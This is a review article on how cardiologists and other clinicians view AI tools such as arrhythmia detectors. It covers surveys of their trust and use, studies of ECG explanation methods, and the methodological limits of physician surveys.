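*A Survey on Perspectives Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Italian Interventional Cardiologists* (Biondi-Zoccai, Biondi-Zoccai and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest answers, from July 2026. Interventional cardiologists treat the heart through catheters, mostly by opening narrowed arteries, so heart rhythm is not their main focus. The researchers sent 5,636 invitations and received 129 completed questionnaires. Nearly 87% of respondents were quite or very interested in using AI in the coming years, and 60.5% already used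 it regularly or occasionally at work. The most common use was research and data analysis (55%). Only 20% used it to interpret images from inside the coronary arteries, and fewer used it during a procedure.

*Artificial intelligence–enabled tools in cardiovascular medicine*, published in 2023 by Schepart, Burton and colleagues, reports an earlier American survey of 90 cardiologists, conducted in November and December 2021, before chatbots became widespread. The drug company Pfizer sponsored the study and employed three of its authors. The survey covered tools ranging from image analysis to programs for communicating with patients. Depending on the tool, 7% to 27% of general cardiologists already used it and 20% to 33% were prepared to start. Among subspecialists, 7% to 35% already used it and 35% to 50% were prepared to start.

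| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | Readiness or interest | Confidence | Self-reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schepart and colleagues | Late 2021 | 90 US cardiologists | 20–50% prepared to start, depending on tool and specialty | 37–42% expected too many false alarms | 7–35%, depending on tool and specialty |
| Rand and colleagues | 2024 | 60 Danish clinicians | 63% interested in using AI for their own patients | About 33% trusted its accuracy, 33% did not | Not among the ten statements |
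| Bouali and colleagues | December 2024 to March 2025 | 756 French professionals | 60% would adopt AI if guidelines endorsed it | 64% of cardiologists highly confident in AI support for treatment decisions | 23% weekly, 40% occasionally |
| Biondi-Zoccai and colleagues | July 2026 | 129 Italian interventional cardiologists | 87% interested in future use | 50% good or high trust | 60.5% regularly or occasionally |

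The American percentages in the last column each cover one tool, while the French and Italian ones count anyone who used any AI, including a chatbot that summarises papers, so the column is not good evidence of a steep rise since 2021. The two European surveys give similar results on that broader measure, with about 63% in France (weekly and occasional users combined) and 60.5% in Italy.

Self-reports may also miss AI built into other tools, which is the use that matters most here. In the interviews that preceded their survey, Schepart and colleagues found that cardiologists were unsure which of their digital tools contained AI. Bouali and colleagues also acknowledge that users may not notice AI inside other software. A cardiologist whose patch-monitor reports come from a company that runs a machine-learning detector could honestly report that she never uses AI.

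### Training, research and the puzzle of age

Bouali and colleagues looked for characteristics associated with weekly AI use and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Among French respondents, 58% of those with AI training used AI weekly (odds of about 1.4), compared with 21% of those without training (odds of about 0.26). The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, or about 5.3.

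People with training may differ in other ways that encourage use, so the researchers adjusted for profession, research work, sex, age and whether the respondent worked at a university hospital. The odds ratio for training fell to 3.22. Among untrained respondents, 21% used AI weekly, so this ratio corresponds to about 46% among trained respondents, which is roughly twice the untrained rate rather than three times.

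| Characteristic | Adjusted odds ratio for weekly AI use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Formal AI training | 3.22 | 1.60–6.55 |
| Research work | 2.94 | 1.90–4.58 |
| Male sex | 1.64 | 1.05–2.59 |
| Age over 40 | 0.62 | 0.40–0.96 |

The interval for training is wide because only 57 respondents had been trained. Bouali and colleagues call education "the most powerful lever" for adoption, but people who already like AI are more likely to sign up for a course. The Italian results have the same problem. In that survey, 19% of untrained respondents reported good or high familiarity with AI, compared with 43.5% of those who had taken one course and 76.5% of those who had taken several. Since respondents rated their own familiarity, some of this difference may simply be people reporting that they had taken a course. A trial that offered training to randomly chosen departments would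 give stronger evidence than either survey.

Weekly use peaked among French respondents aged 50 to 59 and was lower among those under 30 and those 60 or over. After adjustment, however, respondents over 40 had lower odds of weekly use. Combining the heavy users in their fifties with everyone older in a single over-40 group can't fully explain this apparent contradiction. In the published counts, 26% of all respondents over 40 used AI weekly, compared with 22% of the rest, so the older group was slightly ahead before adjustment.

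Adjustment can reverse a comparison in this way when older people more often have another characteristic that encourages use. Research work could plausibly be such a characteristic. Among respondents who reported their professional roles, about 36% of those doing research used AI weekly, compared with 18% of those not doing research. In an invented example, 10 of 100 younger clinicians and 50 of 100 older ones do research.

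| Invented example | Younger clinicians using AI weekly | Older clinicians using AI weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5 of 10 (50%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Others | 18 of 90 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| All | 23 of 100 (23%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

Older clinicians use AI more than younger ones overall because so many of them do research, but they use it less than younger clinicians with the same kind of job. Adjusting for research would therefore bring the odds ratio for older clinicians below 1, as in the French result. Adjusting for training, sex and profession could have a similar effect. Missing answers may matter too, since 23% of weekly users did not report their professional roles, compared with 14% of non-users. A model that adjusts for research may have had to exclude these people.

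The evidence for an age effect is weak. The unadjusted difference could have been due to chance, and the upper end of the adjusted interval, 0.96, is barely below 1. Other surveys are also inconclusive. In Denmark, clinicians with under ten years' experience gave higher average scores than more experienced clinicians for willingness to train (4.0 against 3.5) and interest in using AI (3.8 against 3.4), but neither difference was statistically significant with 30 people in each group. Biondi-Zoccai and colleagues found no clear link between age and use in Italy. In Manninger and colleagues' survey, physicians with experience of wearables were slightly older than those without. Hospitals therefore have little evidence for expecting younger doctors to adopt a detector first.

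Profession made a clearer difference in France, where 61% of allied-health professionals used none of the listed AI tools, compared with 34% of cardiologists. Allied-health professionals were also more likely to want AI to outperform an expert before they would accept it (21%, compared with 7% of cardiologists). Nearly half of the cardiologists would accept AI that matched an average clinician. Nurses and technicians often see a monitor's alarms before any cardiologist does, so the people who handle most of a detector's output could still be dissatisfied with one that cardiologists accept.

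### Interest runs ahead of confidence

In Denmark, almost twice as many clinicians wanted to use AI for their own patients as trusted it to be accurate. Among the Italian respondents, nearly 87% were interested in using AI, 60.5% were comfortable with AI recommendations under a physician's supervision, and 49.6% had good or high trust in it. The emergency physicians were more confident that AI would improve efficiency than that it would improve quality, which also suggests that interest exceeds trust, although this compares two expected benefits and doesn't measure trust directly.

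A clinician can be interested in AI without trusting it. Interest concerns what AI might do in the coming years and requires no commitment, while trust concerns whether to act on an output today. A clinician can also want a tool whose outputs she intends to check. Italian respondents' most common condition for adoption, chosen by 58.9%, was that the physician be able to confirm, change or disregard the recommendation.

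In 2021, at least 85% of the American cardiologists surveyed believed that AI could screen large amounts of data for abnormalities. More than half (57% of general cardiologists and 68% of subspecialists) also expected to have to review findings it flagged even when they were unlikely to matter. Fewer (27% and 40%, respectively) thought that AI would be an additional burden. Some of those who expected the extra checking evidently thought it would be worth the time, or had not yet done much of it.

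France is the main exception to the pattern. 64% of French cardiologists had high confidence in AI support for treatment decisions, rising to 84% if the AI provided explanations, while weekly use was far lower. Differences between the French and Danish scales account for at least some of the gap in confidence, though French cardiologists might also be more trusting. Bouali and colleagues counted any score above 60 out of 100 as high confidence. A score of 61 corresponds to about 3.4 on the Danish scale from 1 to 5, which is closer to "neutral" than to "agree", and the Danish survey counted only a 4 or a 5 as agreement. Some of the French respondents with high confidence might have been classed as undecided in the Danish survey, as a third of its respondents were.

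Measures of willingness vary just as much. Nearly all the Chinese physicians in the survey by Shi and colleagues said they were willing to use AI, but they could answer only "yes" or "no". The Danish clinicians answered on a numbered scale, so those with mixed feelings could choose a 3.

Physicians agree more about what would reassure them. In the 2020 survey on wearables, 62% wanted recommendations from scientific societies. In France, 60% said their adoption of AI would depend on guidelines or scientific evidence, and only 25% on seeing colleagues use it successfully.

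## What do clinicians say would make them trust a tool, and is explanation part of it?

A guideline's endorsement lets a physician trust a detector without knowing how it works. Many clinicians also want to see why the model gave its output on a particular ECG. Others consider proven accuracy enough, as it is for a laboratory test. Few doctors could describe the chemistry behind the troponin test, a blood test for heart muscle damage, yet they act on its results every day.

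### Reasons or results?

Bouali and colleagues found that the prospect of an explanation raised the share of French cardiologists with high confidence in AI from 64% to 84%, and the share of allied-health professionals from 54% to 77%. These are large increases, but respondents had to imagine the explanation, and presumably they imagined a good one.

Most of the British clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed would accept a reliably accurate algorithm without an explanation. One pointed out that current ECG software is already a black box, whose workings users can't see. Another thought that experienced ECG readers also rely partly on instinct. An emergency physician who signs off a department's ECGs wanted "to know less", because staff already have too much to take in. A few interviewees disagreed, because they thought explanations would reveal an algorithm's weaknesses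 and help doctors reassure patients that they understood the machine.

Part of the disagreement is about what "explainability" means. The British researchers defined it as the ability to understand every step an algorithm takes to produce its output, which is far more than a busy clinician needs. The same interviewees liked coloured traces that showed which part of the ECG the algorithm had used.

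In Stockholm, Allgårdh and colleagues heard both positions, sometimes from the same person. One physician compared opaque algorithms to oracles and worried about how doctors would discuss their outputs with patients. Another said doctors need to know which part of the ECG an algorithm has considered, but that complete transparency may be neither feasible nor necessary, and gave troponin as an example. A third thought a bare answer might be enough for some purposes, such as the level of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, but for AF wanted "more solid evidence" than an AI's suggestion.

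That distinction makes sense because a doctor can check the trace for evidence of AF, but a CRP result contains nothing to check.

Also, no detector meets the British interviewees' condition. Even the one that Johnson and colleagues tested raised false alarms, and a cardiologist can tell from its positive predictive values how much to trust the alarms as a group, but not which ones are false. If an explanation showed that the model had responded to a burst of motion artefact, she could dismiss the alarm in seconds. So accuracy and explanation aren't really substitutes, provided that explanations do help clinicians tell good outputs from bad ones.

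### Six users of an atrial fibrillation app

Stacy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, asked 33 American clinicians what mattered to them in QRhythm, an app that recommends treatment for AF rather than detecting arrhythmias. The clinician enters facts such as the age, resting heart rate and symptoms of a patient who already has AF. The app then estimates how often an expert would choose each of four options: controlling the heart rate, restoring a normal rhythm with an electric shock, restoring it with drugs, or using a catheter to destroy the tissue responsible. Most respondents were internists, and 21 were residents (doctors in specialist training).

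| Property of the app | Mean importance, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| It recommends nothing unsafe | 4.7 |
| The information it uses makes clinical sense | 4.5 |
| Its developers derived it from the same population as the clinician's patients | 4.3 |
| The clinician understands its reasoning | 4.3 |
| The clinician can disagree with it | 3.85 |

The clinicians rated each property separately, so they didn't have to trade transparency for safety. With 33 respondents, the differences between 4.3 and 4.5 mean little, though safety clearly mattered more than freedom to disagree. The low score for that freedom is surprising, because the condition Italian interventional cardiologists most often set for adopting AI was being able to overrule it. Perhaps the American clinicians took that freedom for granted, because nothing obliged them to follow the app.

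Only six of the 33 had used QRhythm with real patients, too few for percentages to be meaningful. Three of them somewhat agreed that they trusted its recommendations, two were neutral and one somewhat disagreed. Only two felt that they understood its reasoning somewhat well, although the model should be easy to explain. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and its developers could print the weights on one page.

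### How an ECG explanation is made

Most arrhythmia detectors are neural networks with too many weights for a person to read, so developers commonly use heat maps to explain their outputs. Software typically works backwards through the trained network to calculate how much the output would change if the voltage at each point on the trace changed slightly, then colours the points with the largest effects. Such maps are already on the market. Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* (2025) describes one that covers a 12-lead ECG and scores each lead's influence.

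Another kind of explanation is a ranked list of inputs. LIME, a widely used method, produces one by altering the ECG many times, measuring how the model's output changes, and fitting a simple formula that imitates the model for similar ECGs. The inputs with the largest weights in the formula rank highest. Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025), in *UniCoMTE*, applied LIME to a network that recognises six ECG abnormalities, including AF. The resulting list ranked individual points in the signal, which a clinician would have to find on the trace before interpreting them.

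Li and colleagues prefer a counterfactual, an altered trace that would have produced a different output. Their software takes an abnormal ECG, finds a similar normal one in the training data, and copies pieces of the normal trace into the abnormal one until the model's output changes to "normal". It tries to copy as few pieces as possible, about three on average. The clinician sees the altered trace in red beneath the original.

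Seven clinicians rated these counterfactuals at 3.69 on average, on a scale where 3 meant neutral and 4 helpful. Scores were lowest for sinus bradycardia, a slow but otherwise normal rhythm. In two of the worst examples, the altered trace still showed a heart rate of about 50 beats a minute, which the clinicians reasonably found misleading. But if the altered trace did make the model output "normal", the explanation may have been an accurate picture of a flawed model. Ratings like these measure whether an explanation looks sensible, not whether it accurately describes the model. Li and colleagues also chose only ECGs that the model had classified correctly, so the clinicians never had to spot a mistake. According to the paper's acknowledgements, one of the raters was also an author.

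### Heat maps that follow the tallest wave

A more basic problem is that different heat-map methods can produce very different maps of the same model. Many methods multiply the model's sensitivity at each point by the voltage there. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 and the voltage is 1 millivolt at the peak of the QRS complex, while in the ST segment, the nearly flat stretch that follows, the sensitivity is 2 and the voltage is 0.05 millivolts. The peak scores 0.5 and the ST segment scores 0.1, so the peak looks five times as important even though the model is four times as sensitive to the ST segment.

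Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, found this bias in practice. They applied 13 heat-map methods to models for four heart conditions and compared the coloured regions with those doctors should inspect according to diagnostic guidelines. For ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle), that region is the ST segment. One standard method placed 4.6% of its colour there, while a version adjusted to reduce the influence of signal height placed 63.8%. Random colouring would have placed 38%. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance for at least one condition.

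The guidelines describe what doctors look at, which isn't necessarily what the model used. Comparing the maps with the guidelines therefore can't show which map was right, but two maps this different can't both describe the same model well. A clinician who saw only one map couldn't tell that the other existed.

*Signal or noise?* (Arends et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a much larger test, with 12 methods and 873,710 ECGs. It advised caution and suggested that rigorous validation, models that are interpretable by design, or counterfactuals might serve clinicians better. A reply, *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026), accepted the warning but argued that the problem isn't only technical, because an explanation also has to support a clinical decision.

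Neither test covers the main evidence for AF, which is the uneven gaps between beats. Gumpfer and colleagues analysed heartbeats one at a time, and Arends and colleagues used median beats, which combine all the beats in a recording into one typical beat. The other sign of AF is the absence of P waves, which is awkward to show with a coloured patch.

Developers rarely check their explanations with clinicians. *ECG-XPLAIM*, a paper on an arrhythmia detector with built-in heat maps, cites a review of cardiology studies, which found that 43% of the studies did not assess the quality of their explanations and 11% involved clinicians in the assessment.

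### Do explanations improve decisions?

Clinicians usually like explanations when they see them. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes an arrhythmia detector whose developers showed 12 cardiologists written reports on why the model had classified certain heartbeats as normal or abnormal. Eleven agreed that the report "increases trust", and nine would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. But the cardiologists gave only opinions, and more trust is an improvement only if the output is reliable. One of the British interviewees thought that colouring part of a trace "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". The interviewee meant this as praise, but the colouring would add weight to a wrong conclusion too.

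Medical imaging has far more experiments on explanations than electrocardiography does. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. Some of these improvements in performance must be due to the AI's answer rather than its explanation. In one example, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that included heat maps, but that comparison doesn't show how much the heat maps added.

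To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to show people the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards, or give the explanation to only half of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment from the wider research on AI assistance, took the first approach with about 27 people (estimated from its statistics). Participants' accuracy rose to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, but their confidence increased with the explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by copying its answers.

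Experience seems to affect the result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which internists and emergency physicians read chest X-rays more accurately when the AI marked the suspicious area. Radiologists became more confident but not significantly more accurate. The form of the explanation matters too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, cites a 2024 experiment in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to image features than with ones based on typical examples.

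Explanations can make people more accurate even if they don't understand them. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on a 2026 experiment with skin images, in which every type of explanation made non-experts more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Deferring helps only when the AI is more accurate than the person using it. Explanations written by a language model were especially persuasive and raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong.

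Some tools display a confidence score, which is simpler than an explanation but can have the same effect. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment on breast cancer with 28 health professionals. High scores increased trust and led participants to rely on the AI too much, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores reduced trust and made participants take longer.

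In the experiment closest to arrhythmia detection, reported in *Painting the Black Box White*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) gave 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena 20 ECGs, along with diagnoses and written explanations presented as an AI's. A cardiologist had written all the explanations, including one for AF that cited absent P waves and irregular QRS complexes. The researchers set the accuracy of the diagnoses at 70% and made eight of the 20 explanations wrong or not fully relevant. By the end, the less experienced readers trusted AI for ECG reading significantly more than at the start, while the experts' trust had not changed significantly.

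The less experienced readers therefore gained trust in an assistant that had repeatedly misled them. The explanations may not have caused this. No group received diagnoses alone, so the study could not isolate the explanations' effect. The first five cases, in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, could also have left a lasting good impression. The researchers put these cases first to avoid provoking unnecessary distrust.

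A newer registered trial, *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025), includes the missing comparison group. In its design, about 130 physicians and medical students look for heart attacks on ECGs. All see the AI's estimated probability, and a randomly chosen half also see a heat map. The trial was due to finish in December 2025, but its registry entry lists no results. Any results would apply more to heart attacks than to arrhythmias.

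For now, explanations seem more likely to increase clinicians' confidence than their accuracy, except perhaps among less experienced clinicians. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz similarly write that clinicians find ECG heat maps somewhat reassuring but seldom change what they do because of them. For an arrhythmia detector, the most useful explanation may be the simplest, which is to include in the report the ten seconds of a two-week recording that triggered the alarm. A cardiologist can then read the strip and decide for herself whether it shows VT, even though it doesn't tell her how the model works.

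### Validation, guidelines, developers and liability

Clinicians also want evidence from patients like their own. QRhythm's respondents rated a match with their own patient population as highly as understanding the app's reasoning. In Stockholm, one physician wanted validation to establish when a doctor may rely on the AI without reading the ECG, and others wanted monitoring to continue after launch. The Ethiopian clinicians interviewed by Boltena and colleagues said the system also needs good-quality recordings.

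This condition is probably the best justified, because a positive predictive value from a cardiology clinic would mislead a GP who screens healthy people. A local check needn't be large. If cardiologists reviewed 100 AF alarms from their own hospital and found 80 correct, the true share would probably lie between 71% and 87%. They would also need to read a sample of recordings without alarms to look for missed cases.

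Guidelines spare each hospital some of this work. The French respondents were far more likely to make adoption depend on guidelines or scientific evidence than on colleagues' success. A Stockholm physician hoped specialist associations would issue ethical guidance, so that a doctor who disagreed with a patient would not have "to sit entirely alone".

The French respondents also ranked what would help them adopt AI. Training came first, with an estimated 41% chance of being a respondent's top choice, followed by a good fit with existing workflows at 29%. Respondents with AI training had almost six times the odds of high trust in AI diagnoses, after adjustment for age, profession and other characteristics. However, the confidence interval for this odds ratio runs from 2 to 25, and they may have trusted AI before they were trained.

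There is less evidence that clinicians care who built a tool. One Stockholm physician wanted to limit commercial influence. Mooghali, Stroud and colleagues (2023), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Trustworthy and Ethical AI-enabled Medical Care*, reviewed 145 papers published by May 2022. They listed the fear that companies put profit before patients among the main barriers to trust in cardiovascular AI. Only 22 of those papers reported original research, so the list may reflect the views of academic commentators more than those of practising clinicians.

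Explanation also matters for liability. One of the Stockholm physicians reasoned that if nobody knows how an algorithm reached its conclusion, the physician must be the one to choose the treatment. Allgårdh and colleagues warn that doctors could become formally responsible for outputs they have no good way to verify. This risk is greater with a prediction of future AF than with a detected arrhythmia, because the doctor can't check the prediction on the trace and has only the model's validation record to rely on.

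## How far can the survey answers be believed?

Most of the opinions described so far come from clinicians who chose to answer questions about AI. Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues (2025), in *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, reviewed 115 surveys of physicians and trainees, published between 2018 and 2024. All used convenience samples. Of the 115, 101 were about AI in healthcare generally, and only 14 were about a particular application, such as software that reads chest X-rays. The surveys of cardiologists have much the same faults. Some of these faults could shift a result by a few points and others could reverse it, so it helps to estimate the size of each.

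### The clinicians who don't reply

Suppose a cardiology society asks 1,000 clinicians about an arrhythmia detector and 200 reply, 160 of them (80%) favourably. The true share of favourable clinicians could be anywhere from 16% (160 in 1,000), if the other 800 all dislike the detector, to 96% (960 in 1,000), if they all like it. Neither extreme is likely, but they can't be ruled out from the replies alone. The gap between the two bounds always equals the share of people who did not reply, here 80 percentage points.

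Real surveys of physicians often have lower response rates. For *Perceptions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among frontline physicians and physicians’ assistants*, Dean, Seecheran and colleagues (2024) emailed 12,290 clinicians in Kansas in February and March 2023. They received 532 responses (4.3%), and 394 people finished the questionnaire. On the statement that AI can improve diagnostics, 55.6% chose "agree". Among everyone invited, the share who would have done so could be anywhere from about 2% to more than 98%. These opinions date from the first months of widespread chatbot use, but low response rates are still common. Only 2.3% of the invitations to the Italian survey in July 2026 produced a completed questionnaire.

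Dean and colleagues calculated that they needed 373 responses for a margin of error of five percentage points, and they got more. But the calculation holds only if respondents are drawn at random. With volunteers, the error could be far larger than five points, however many reply.

Physicians used to answer surveys more often. *Response rates in postal surveys of healthcare professionals between 1996 and 2005* (Cook, Dickinson and Eccles, 2009) found an average response rate of 57.5% among doctors, already lower than in the previous decade. Researchers have since moved to online surveys, which are cheaper but get fewer replies than any other kind, according to *A randomised controlled trial of email versus mailed invitation letter*.

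For some surveys, nobody can calculate a response rate. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* surveyed 941 American academic physicians, relying on the coordinators of training programmes to forward the questionnaire. The researchers don't know how many coordinators did so, and they acknowledge that institutions interested in AI may have supplied many of the answers.

Rand and colleagues did not calculate a response rate for the Danish survey either, but they report that most of the cardiologists present took part, which is probably a much better rate than any email survey gets. The survey's weakness is that it covered only departments taking part in a trial of an AI model. Departments that volunteer for such a trial may be keener on AI than others, or their clinicians may have become more sceptical after seeing a model up close. Giving the same ten statements to departments outside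 the trial would show which.

### How the silent ones differ

A low response rate matters only if non-respondents would have answered differently. Surveys on other medical subjects suggest that non-respondents often have less experience with the topic. In *The use of opioids at the end of life*, 406 of 989 Dutch physicians completed a full questionnaire, and 78 others filled in a short form instead. Of those who completed the full questionnaire, 99% had prescribed opioids in the past year and 97% had experience of end-of-life care, compared with 85% and 84% of those who filled in the short form. Physicians who returned neither may have had even less experience.

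Age and sex are less informative. *Case management training needs to support vocational rehabilitation for case managers* cites several studies in which GPs who did not respond were older and less interested in the topic. But in *Physicians' norms and attitudes towards substance use in colleague physicians*, a Dutch survey with a 47% response rate, the respondents were older, by about a year. A sample with a representative mix of ages may therefore still have an unrepresentative mix of opinions.

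If AI follows the same pattern, surveys overstate how many cardiologists use it, because users are more likely to answer. The effect on reported attitudes is harder to predict, since strong opponents also have a reason to reply. In Hwang and colleagues' review, 99 of the 115 survey reports mentioned some risk of this kind.

The best remedy is to contact a random sample of the people who did not reply. In the invented survey, the society could telephone 100 of the 800. If all 100 answered and 50 were favourable, the estimate for the whole group would be 20% × 80% (those who replied) + 80% × 50% (those who did not), or 56%. Allowing for chance in the sample of 100, the true share would probably lie between 48% and 64%. The calls would have narrowed the range from 80 percentage points to 16. Cook and colleagues found that only 17% of papers tried to assess bias from non-response.

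An easier check is to compare people who answered the first invitation with those who answered only after reminders. *The Minimal Clinically Important Difference for Achievement of Substantial Reperfusion*, a survey of physicians about stroke treatment, explains that late respondents should resemble non-respondents because they would have been non-respondents if the survey had closed earlier. *Mapping the Evolving AI Preferences and Care Needs in Orthopedic Transitional Care* applied this check to 752 patients and found that the same share of early and late respondents, 80.3%, were willing to use AI systems. This is mildly reassuring, but people who never reply may still differ from those who reply late.

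Researchers can also recruit a panel before they choose the subject. *A method for achieving high response rates in national surveys* (Brtnikova, Crane and colleagues, 2018) describes 13 internet and postal surveys of American primary care physicians who had already joined a network. The researchers paid no one to answer. Physicians who join such a network are presumably more willing than others to answer surveys. But they join without knowing that a survey will be about AI, so enthusiasm for AI has little influence on who joins.

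### Small numbers

Even in a perfectly random sample, chance can move the result a long way when few people answer. The Wilson method gives the range of true percentages that fit a result reasonably well. For a share p among n respondents, the 95% interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The more familiar formula for a 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails in very small samples. If all six clinicians who tried the QRhythm app with patients had trusted it, the formula would have given an interval from 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty. The Wilson interval would have run from 61% to 100%.

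| Result | Respondents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Danish clinicians interested in using AI for their own patients | 38 of 60 (63%) | 51% to 74% |
| Danish clinicians who trusted AI to be accurate | about 20 of 60 (33%) | 23% to 46% |
| QRhythm users who somewhat agreed that they trusted it | 3 of 6 (50%) | 19% to 81% |
| French respondents who used AI at least weekly | 172 of 731 (24%) | 21% to 27% |

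The Danish survey is large enough to support its main finding, that interest exceeds trust, because the two intervals don't overlap. But it is too small to show whether a clear majority of Danish cardiologists are interested. The QRhythm result is compatible with anywhere from one in five to four in five clinicians trusting the app. The French interval is narrow, but it accounts only for chance. If weekly users were twice as likely as others to answer the survey, the estimate would be badly wrong and the interval would be just as narrow.

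Small interview studies are much better for finding clinicians' reasons than for estimating how many clinicians hold them. If a share p of clinicians have some worry, and researchers interview n of them at random, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Twelve interviews, the number in the Stockholm study, would have a 93% chance of including someone with a worry shared by one clinician in five, but only a 46% chance if one in twenty shared it. Real interviewees are not a random sample and may not mention every worry, so these figures are optimistic, but they show why a dozen interviews can reveal most of the common objections.

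All six QRhythm users agreed that the app would be easy to learn, but Stacy and colleagues report that four ranked the clinical soundness of its recommendations as their greatest concern. A developer could reasonably conclude that these users doubted the app's advice rather than its interface. A larger survey would be needed to establish how many other clinicians have the same doubts.

### What "AI" means to the person answering

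Like the Danish survey, *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, a recent survey of French health professionals, left "AI" undefined. It used "AI-based solutions" to cover everything from image analysis to administrative software. Each answer to such a broad question averages the respondent's views of whatever tools came to mind.

Clinicians' opinions of AI in general are also a poor substitute for their opinions of a particular tool. *Modeling the influence of attitudes, trust, and beliefs on endoscopists' acceptance* examined what predicts whether endoscopists, doctors who inspect the gut with a camera, accept the AI applications already available to them. Their general attitude to AI had no direct effect on acceptance in the study's model. Acceptance depended on whether they trusted the particular applications to work, and on their beliefs about AI.

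Trust also varies with the patient. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) asked 57 acute-care clinicians about four kinds of patient. Three-quarters (interval 63% to 84%) trusted AI for stable patients on a ward, compared with 44% (32% to 57%) for critically ill patients in intensive care. Reporting these intervals is good practice with so few respondents. A single question about trust would not have shown this difference. Asking about an arrhythmia detector's alarms as a whole would be a similar mistake, because its AF alarms may be mostly right and its VT alarms mostly wrong.

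Clinicians also disagree about what counts as using AI. In Bouali and colleagues' French survey, 37% of respondents said they never used AI, but 44% reported using no AI tools when asked which kinds they used. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 7% gave answers that seem to conflict. Chatbots may be the reason, because the survey covered them separately. A cardiologist who used only a chatbot could truthfully say she used AI occasionally and then tick none of the tools. Both figures are defensible, but a hospital planning a training course would want to know which question its figure came from.

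The opposite mistake, failing to notice AI inside other software, is harder to correct. The Philips survey *AI in practice* (2026) defines AI-enabled tools to include those that work behind the scenes, but clinicians may still not know which tools these are. Researchers could get a list of installed software from the hospital and ask clinicians about each product by name.

Many respondents have never used the tool they are judging, or have used nothing like it. In Kansas, Dean and colleagues found no significant difference in trust in AI between clinicians with experience of it and those with almost none. Both groups had a median score of 3.0, the neutral point. But the middle half of scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.1 in the inexperienced group and from 2.0 to 3.5 in the experienced group. Experience may have pushed people towards firmer opinions in both directions, which a comparison of medians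 can't show. People with firmer opinions may also have sought out the experience.

Testing the questions on a few people first can catch many of these problems. For *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a German survey from 2021 and 2022, 11 volunteers thought aloud as they completed the questionnaire. A cardiologist who wonders aloud whether a question refers to ChatGPT, for example, reveals unclear wording that no statistical test would find afterwards.

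### Statements that invite agreement

Nine of the ten Danish statements are favourable to AI. Respondents could agree that AI would improve outcomes, safety and their own decisions, but no statement suggested that it would distract them or add work. This matters because some people tend to agree with any statement put to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* reports evidence of acquiescence in agree–disagree scales, and finds that questions whose answer options are specific to the subject measure opinions better. "Would AI make this task quicker, slower or neither?" is a better question than "Do you agree that AI will save you time?"

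Acquiescence can't explain all the Danish answers, since a third of the clinicians disagreed that they trusted AI to be accurate. The Kansas questionnaire gives a clearer test because it included statements both for and against AI. Respondents agreed with many of them, including statements of concern about liability and regulation. But those who saw more risk in AI were much less willing to use it, with a correlation of −0.72 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). If respondents had simply tended to agree with every statement, the correlation would have been positive. Acquiescence may have added a few points to each result, but most respondents evidently paid attention to the content.

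Researchers can measure respondents' tendency to agree with any statement by giving a randomly chosen half of them the opposite statement. Suppose 65% of one half agree that a detector will save them time, and 50% of the other half agree that it will cost them time. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of clinicians would agree with whichever statement they were given.

The tenth Danish statement was "I believe my colleagues will adopt AI earlier than I will". The average answer was 2.8, which indicates slight disagreement. In a typical department some people adopt a tool before their colleagues and others after, so the average should be near 3. Rand and colleagues suggest that respondents had above-average expectations of themselves. The keenest clinicians may also have been more likely to fill in the questionnaire, though most of those present completed it. Either explanation would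 mean that the survey overstates readiness. However, the difference of 0.2 could be due to chance. If the answers varied by about one point around the average, which is typical of such scales, the margin of error with 60 people would be about 0.25.

### Turning answers into scores

Roughly equal numbers of the Danish clinicians agreed and disagreed that they trusted AI's accuracy, but their average of 3.0 makes them look indifferent. Readers can see the split because Rand and colleagues published the percentages as well as the averages. The distinction matters because a hospital would respond differently to a department full of undecided people than to one with two opposed camps. Averaging also treats the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and nobody has shown that it is.

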